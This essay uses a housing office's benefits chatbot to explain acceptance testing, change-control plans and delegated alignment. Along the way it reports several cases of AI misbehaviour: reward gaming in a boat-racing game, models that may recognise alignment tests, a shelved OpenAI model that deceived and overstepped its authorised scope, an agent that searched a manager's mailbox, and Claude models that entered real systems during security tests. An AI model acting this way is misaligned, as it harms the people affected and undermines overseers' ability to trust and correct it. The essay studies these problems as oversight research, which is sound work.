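If the chatbot is wrong 3% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.97 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 2.94 = 1, so the bet is fair. If it is wrong less often, the office loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair or losing bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check its money as often as it likes and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

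Suppose a new test starts when the supplier replaces the model, and caseworkers find these mistakes:

| Week | Wrong answers out of 25 | Money at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | $0.14 |
| 3 | 2 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 3 | $1.92 |
| 5 | 2 | $4.01 |
| 6 | 3 | $26.10 |

The alarm comes in week 6, after 11 mistakes in 150 answers. The ordinary weekly test would have raised it in week 4, so the office gets fewer false alarms but detects the change later. The extra delay depends on the size of the change. If the error rate had jumped to 10% when the test began, the alarm would have come within three weeks about two-thirds of the time.

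The test reacts more slowly after a long good period. Eight weeks without a mistake would reduce the money to $0.000004, which would then take about 12 weeks to reach $20 at a 10% error rate. To reduce this delay, the office can start a new test each month and keep the earlier ones running. It can't reset the money to $1 whenever it gets low, because that would break the guarantee. With 12 tests a year and an alarm at $240 instead of $20, the chance of any false alarm from that year's tests is still at most 5%. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the alarm would typically come about five weeks after the next test starts. That is too slow for the most harmful mistakes, so the office needs a separate rule for tenants whom the chatbot wrongly turns away.

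### Approving a range of changes in advance

Requiring a full acceptance test after every small change would be expensive and might discourage the supplier from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faces the same problem with AI software that manufacturers want to keep improving. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change to an approved device. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

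Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the protocol. It generally has to apply again for a significant change that the plan does not cover.

The housing office could put a much shorter plan into its contract:

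| Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Copying an updated benefits page | Nothing, but the supplier keeps a dated copy. |
| Rewording the instructions | The supplier repeats the 50 weekly questions and explains every changed answer. |
| A minor update to the same model | Caseworkers mark 100 new questions, and the chatbot reaches an agreed score. |
| A different model or another language | The chatbot passes a new acceptance test. |
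| Access to tenants' claim files | The city agrees to a new contract. |

The FDA has specialists to judge whether a manufacturer's protocol is good enough, but the housing office has only its caseworkers. The model's developer may also force a change that doesn't fit the plan's timetable. If the chatbot can't pass a new acceptance test before the developer retires the old model, the office has to send tenants to the phone line until the chatbot passes.

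Small approved changes can also add up to a large one. If ten updates each lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, a chatbot that started at 98% would end at 95%, and a test of 100 questions would probably miss each individual drop. The office should compare every new version with the one it accepted in March and rerun the full acceptance test at least once a year.

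## What buying AI shows about delegated alignment

The housing office checks what its chatbot tells tenants, but it relies on the developer of the rented model for the more basic task of making sure that the model tries to help people and does not deceive them. Researchers call this alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what the people it works for want. Delegated alignment means relying on a developer, or on another AI, to achieve this.

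Nearly everyone who uses AI delegates its alignment, and developers are now delegating some of their own work to AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one critic's list of worrying facts about Anthropic, including that its model Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ordinary business. The figure does not measure how much of that work people check.

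A developer can do far more than a housing office. It can change a model's training, study its internal activity and run any test it likes. But like the office, it wants something it can't fully write down, and it increasingly has to accept work it can't fully judge.

### Contracts and rewards both have gaps

A complete contract would state what the supplier earns for every action in every situation, so the supplier would never gain by doing something the buyer did not want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people can almost never write such a contract, and that AI developers have the same problem. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

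In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by scoring what it does, using a rule called the reward function. A complete reward function would give the right score to every action in every situation. OpenAI once used the points in a boat-racing game as the reward. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions. The last column applies these reasons to the housing chatbot.

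| Gaps in contracts | Gaps in reward functions | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation. | Designers overlook side effects. | Nobody mentions lodgers. |
| Thinking and drafting cost money. | Design and engineering cost money. | Caseworkers stop writing rare cases when the budget runs out. |
| A court could not verify some facts. | Nobody knows how to train a system for some goals. | Nobody can measure whether tenants feel respected. |
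| The parties expect to renegotiate. | The developer expects to revise the reward. | The office keeps a list of criteria for the next version. |
| A third party will settle disputes. | A third party will settle unclear cases. | Ruth Adeyemi rules on doubtful answers. |
| One side hides what it knows. | Designers withhold information from a system, or a system protects its current reward. | The supplier knows that lodgers cause errors and doesn't bring it up. |

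Yet people sign incomplete contracts all the time and often get roughly what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by comparing a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room with a person who is paid for the same job. If somebody puts a vase in the way, the robot will knock it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. The person will walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed.

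Her contract therefore includes implied terms, which courts, customs and shared understanding supply. Both sides know this when they sign, so they can risk leaving things out. The housing office relied on an implied term when it limited the chatbot to questions about housing benefit. Its caseworkers would still want it to give the emergency shelter's number to a tenant who has nowhere to sleep tonight.

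### What an AI would need

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI will need similar help from outside its reward function. They don't propose giving it a list of human values, because they think writing one is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right way to treat the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the injured people.

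The system would instead need to predict how the community around it would judge an action, and weigh a bad judgement against taking it. Courts and employers enforce some of these judgements by punishing people, which seems hard to do to a machine. But people also feel guilt when nobody punishes them. A developer could imitate guilt by training a system to treat an action as worse when it predicts that people would condemn it.

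This was an untested research proposal. Language models have since made the prediction part look easier, because they learn from a great deal of text in which people praise and blame one another. Acting on the prediction is a separate problem. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the agent that searched a manager's mailbox to improve an email might well have been able to explain why people would object to the search.

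*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Gillian Hadfield also worked on, extends the argument to language models. It defines a contract as a pair (a, r), where a is the model's action, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and r is the reward for an answer. The user sees only the answer, not the probabilities behind it, much as a city sees the finished chatbot but not the supplier's effort.

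Developers usually estimate r by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made, so the scores are reliable only for the kinds of answers that people compared. If nobody compared answers about lodgers, the formula still scores them, and the language model is still trained on those scores.

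Stanczak and colleagues look to society for ways to fill such gaps. Social norms could stop a model from recommending a bar in a place where people are not allowed to drink. They also draw on economics for ways to weigh the wishes of groups that disagree, on contract law for outside documentation and oversight, and on political institutions for written principles that a model applies to its own answers. Because some uncertainty will always remain, they also want the people a model affects to help decide how it should behave. The housing office did a little of this when it asked tenants and advice groups to correct its list of harms.

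The paper states a position and deliberately leaves out how to build what it proposes. Its comparison to contracts also goes too far in one respect. The researchers describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract, where rejection means that training fails to produce the desired answers. A supplier that rejects a contract walks away and the buyer can look for another, but when training fails, the developer still has the model and may not notice the failure.

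### Where a model is unlike a supplier

The city can sue its supplier, withhold an instalment or hire somebody else. Lawsuits and financial penalties would not work on the model because it owns nothing, so the contract has to make a company or person with money responsible for what the model does. This is one reason to keep a supplier involved even when AI agents do most of its work.

A training reward changes the model itself, whereas a bonus appeals to a supplier's existing wish for money. If the city pays a bonus for the wrong thing, its supplier may still understand what the city meant and can change course as soon as the payment changes. A model trained on the wrong reward may keep the resulting behavior until somebody finds the problem and retrains it.

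The lesson that measured work crowds out unmeasured work therefore still holds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to self-driving cars, where developers can easily reward speed but not consideration for other drivers. Developers may do better to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker signal for considerate driving still affects how the car drives.

The prospect of renewal motivates a supplier because the company will still want profit next year, but a model may have no interests that last from one conversation to the next. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI and its designer share a goal in principle, since the designer sets it. A conflict arises once the system pursues a reward that differs from what people value. They consider it more speculative that a powerful system might resist having its reward changed. In either case, a buyer cannot enforce a model's promise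 to behave well.

Some of the economics of hidden quality might still apply. Employers who can't see ability sometimes pay more to people with degrees, which works if able people need less effort to earn one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might signal alignment in a similar way. A misaligned system loses more by its own standards when a human overrules it, because the human's choice is further from the one it would have made. But a system could ask about harmless matters and stay silent about the rest, as they point out, so counting its questions would not be enough.

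Buyers can test AI models more thoroughly than people because models can be copied. A tester can put a model in the same situation 1,000 times and change one detail at a time, but a caseworker who faces the same tenant again will remember the first meeting. Acceptance tests that need many repeated trials therefore suit models better than people, as long as the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation group METR (2026) disagreed mainly because the model may have recognised its alignment tests.

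Copies of a model also fail together. If 100 caseworkers each have an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding a new rule, about five will get it wrong, and a colleague will probably notice. If the office instead uses 100 copies of one model with the same error rate, there is a 5% chance that every copy gets the rule wrong. The second checker should therefore be a person or a quite different model.

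### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers' own safety assessments show how experts handle the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, some about what the company's models can do in secret and others about how they are inclined to behave. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

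Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

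An argument from limited capabilities can be sound and still go out of date quickly. A simplified version of it is

risk = chance that the model is misaligned × chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe

To use invented numbers, suppose the evidence shows only that a model's chance of being misaligned is at most 20%. If a misaligned model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be at most one in 5,000. If a more capable misaligned model had a one in ten chance, the limit would rise to one in 50, even with the same evidence about alignment. The housing office's safest precaution also depends on what the system is able to do. Its chatbot can't alter tenants' claims because the city never connected it to them, and that protection would end if the city connected them.

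METR had already relied partly on models' limited capabilities in its review of an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2025). Relying on such limits is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

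The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026).

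Better access did not let outsiders check the reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Suppliers gave the GovAI Coalition much the same reason for leaving its forms blank. METR was allowed to disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know which ones they must take on trust.

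### Work with an acceptance test and work without one

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (2026), it did worse than its predecessor on two tests of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done.

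This time OpenAI had tests for the faults, unlike with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it gave up a planned product because of the results. That is good evidence that the company takes its tests seriously, but it doesn't show how often a bad model passes them, because nobody outside the company has a count of the bad models that got through.

Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. In the housing project, the equivalent would be letting the supplier write the questions, choose the pass mark and announce the result. A developer could also train its next model specifically on the tests the last one failed. A pass would then mean less, so the housing office keeps a spare set of questions for retests.

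A clear test would also help if AI did the alignment research. For example, if a developer has a reliable measure of flattery, AI agents asked to reduce a model's flattery can try ideas and keep only those that improve the score. But the results are only as good as the measure, and larger models may fail in ways that nobody has learned to measure yet.

Choosing which research is worth doing is harder to delegate, because it is hard to tell quickly whether the choice was right. The developer could compare a model's choices with those of experts. Suppose experts mark the better of two safety proposals in each of 100 pairs. A model agrees with them on 60 pairs, and a second group of experts agrees with the first on 75.

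With only 100 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may be little better than chance. The second group's score also matters, because if experts agree with one another only three times in four, their choices are a much less reliable oracle than the savings limit on a benefits page.

Small differences in a judge's accuracy compound when a developer has many ideas to choose from. Suppose a developer puts eight proposals through a three-round knockout. A judge that picks the better proposal 60% of the time will keep the best one to the end 22% of the time (0.6³). A judge that is right 75% of the time will do so 42% of the time, and choosing by coin flip will do so 12.5% of the time. Real contests between very good and very bad proposals would be easier to judge, but a developer that delegated the choice to such a judge would usually pursue something other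 than the best idea.

An agent that can measure its results might recover from a bad idea within hours, while a bad choice between research proposals may take years to show. If agents doing delegated research can easily improve whatever has a score, developers will probably make faster progress on the failures they measure, and falling failure rates may reassure people about problems that nobody measures.

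### Whether to delegate work that nobody can judge

Optimists can reply that better tests and outside reviewers will be enough. OpenAI's tests stopped a model, and preparing for an outside review has already exposed an incident that a developer had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts that the scan had missed, and Anthropic discovered the omission only while collecting records for METR.

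Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incident of similar severity. No team of people could have read that many, so developers who want checks on this scale have to delegate some of the work to AI. The search did find all four known incidents again. This is a useful test of the method, like adding known wrong answers to a pile that caseworkers have to mark, but four incidents are too few to show much about how many subtler cases the search would miss.

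Adding reviewers will help most with faults that leave a trace in a transcript, such as an unauthorised login. It will help less if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, or if the question is whether a research direction will matter in five years. METR has also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so showing it to more people would not necessarily settle which one was right.

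Sceptics conclude instead that a principal who cannot judge the work should not delegate it. This objection is hard to answer for the most consequential decisions, because a bad safety proposal can look as good as a sound one to both people and models, and nobody may find out which it was until developers have built on it. But as a general rule it would forbid too much. Patients accept operations they can't assess, and under such a rule the housing office could not have built any chatbot, so its tenants would still have to wait on the phone for staff who get 6% of answers wrong.

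The disagreement depends largely on whether somebody would notice a mistake in time to undo it. A caseworker who finds a wrong answer about savings can call the tenant and correct it, so the city can delegate those answers and check a sample. If the system ended a claim automatically, the tenant could lose her home before anyone reviewed the decision, so the city should leave that decision to its staff. A developer can divide its research in a similar way. It can let agents search for methods that reduce a measured failure, as long as people test the results on cases the agents have not seen. The developer can keep the decision about what to measure.

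The developer can also try to make some of the remaining work checkable. Before trusting a model to review safety proposals, for example, it could take 50 sound proposals, plant a serious flaw in half of them and count how many of the flaws the model finds. Good results would justify using the model to look for flaws of that kind. The researchers would still have to decide which of the sound proposals to fund for the next year.
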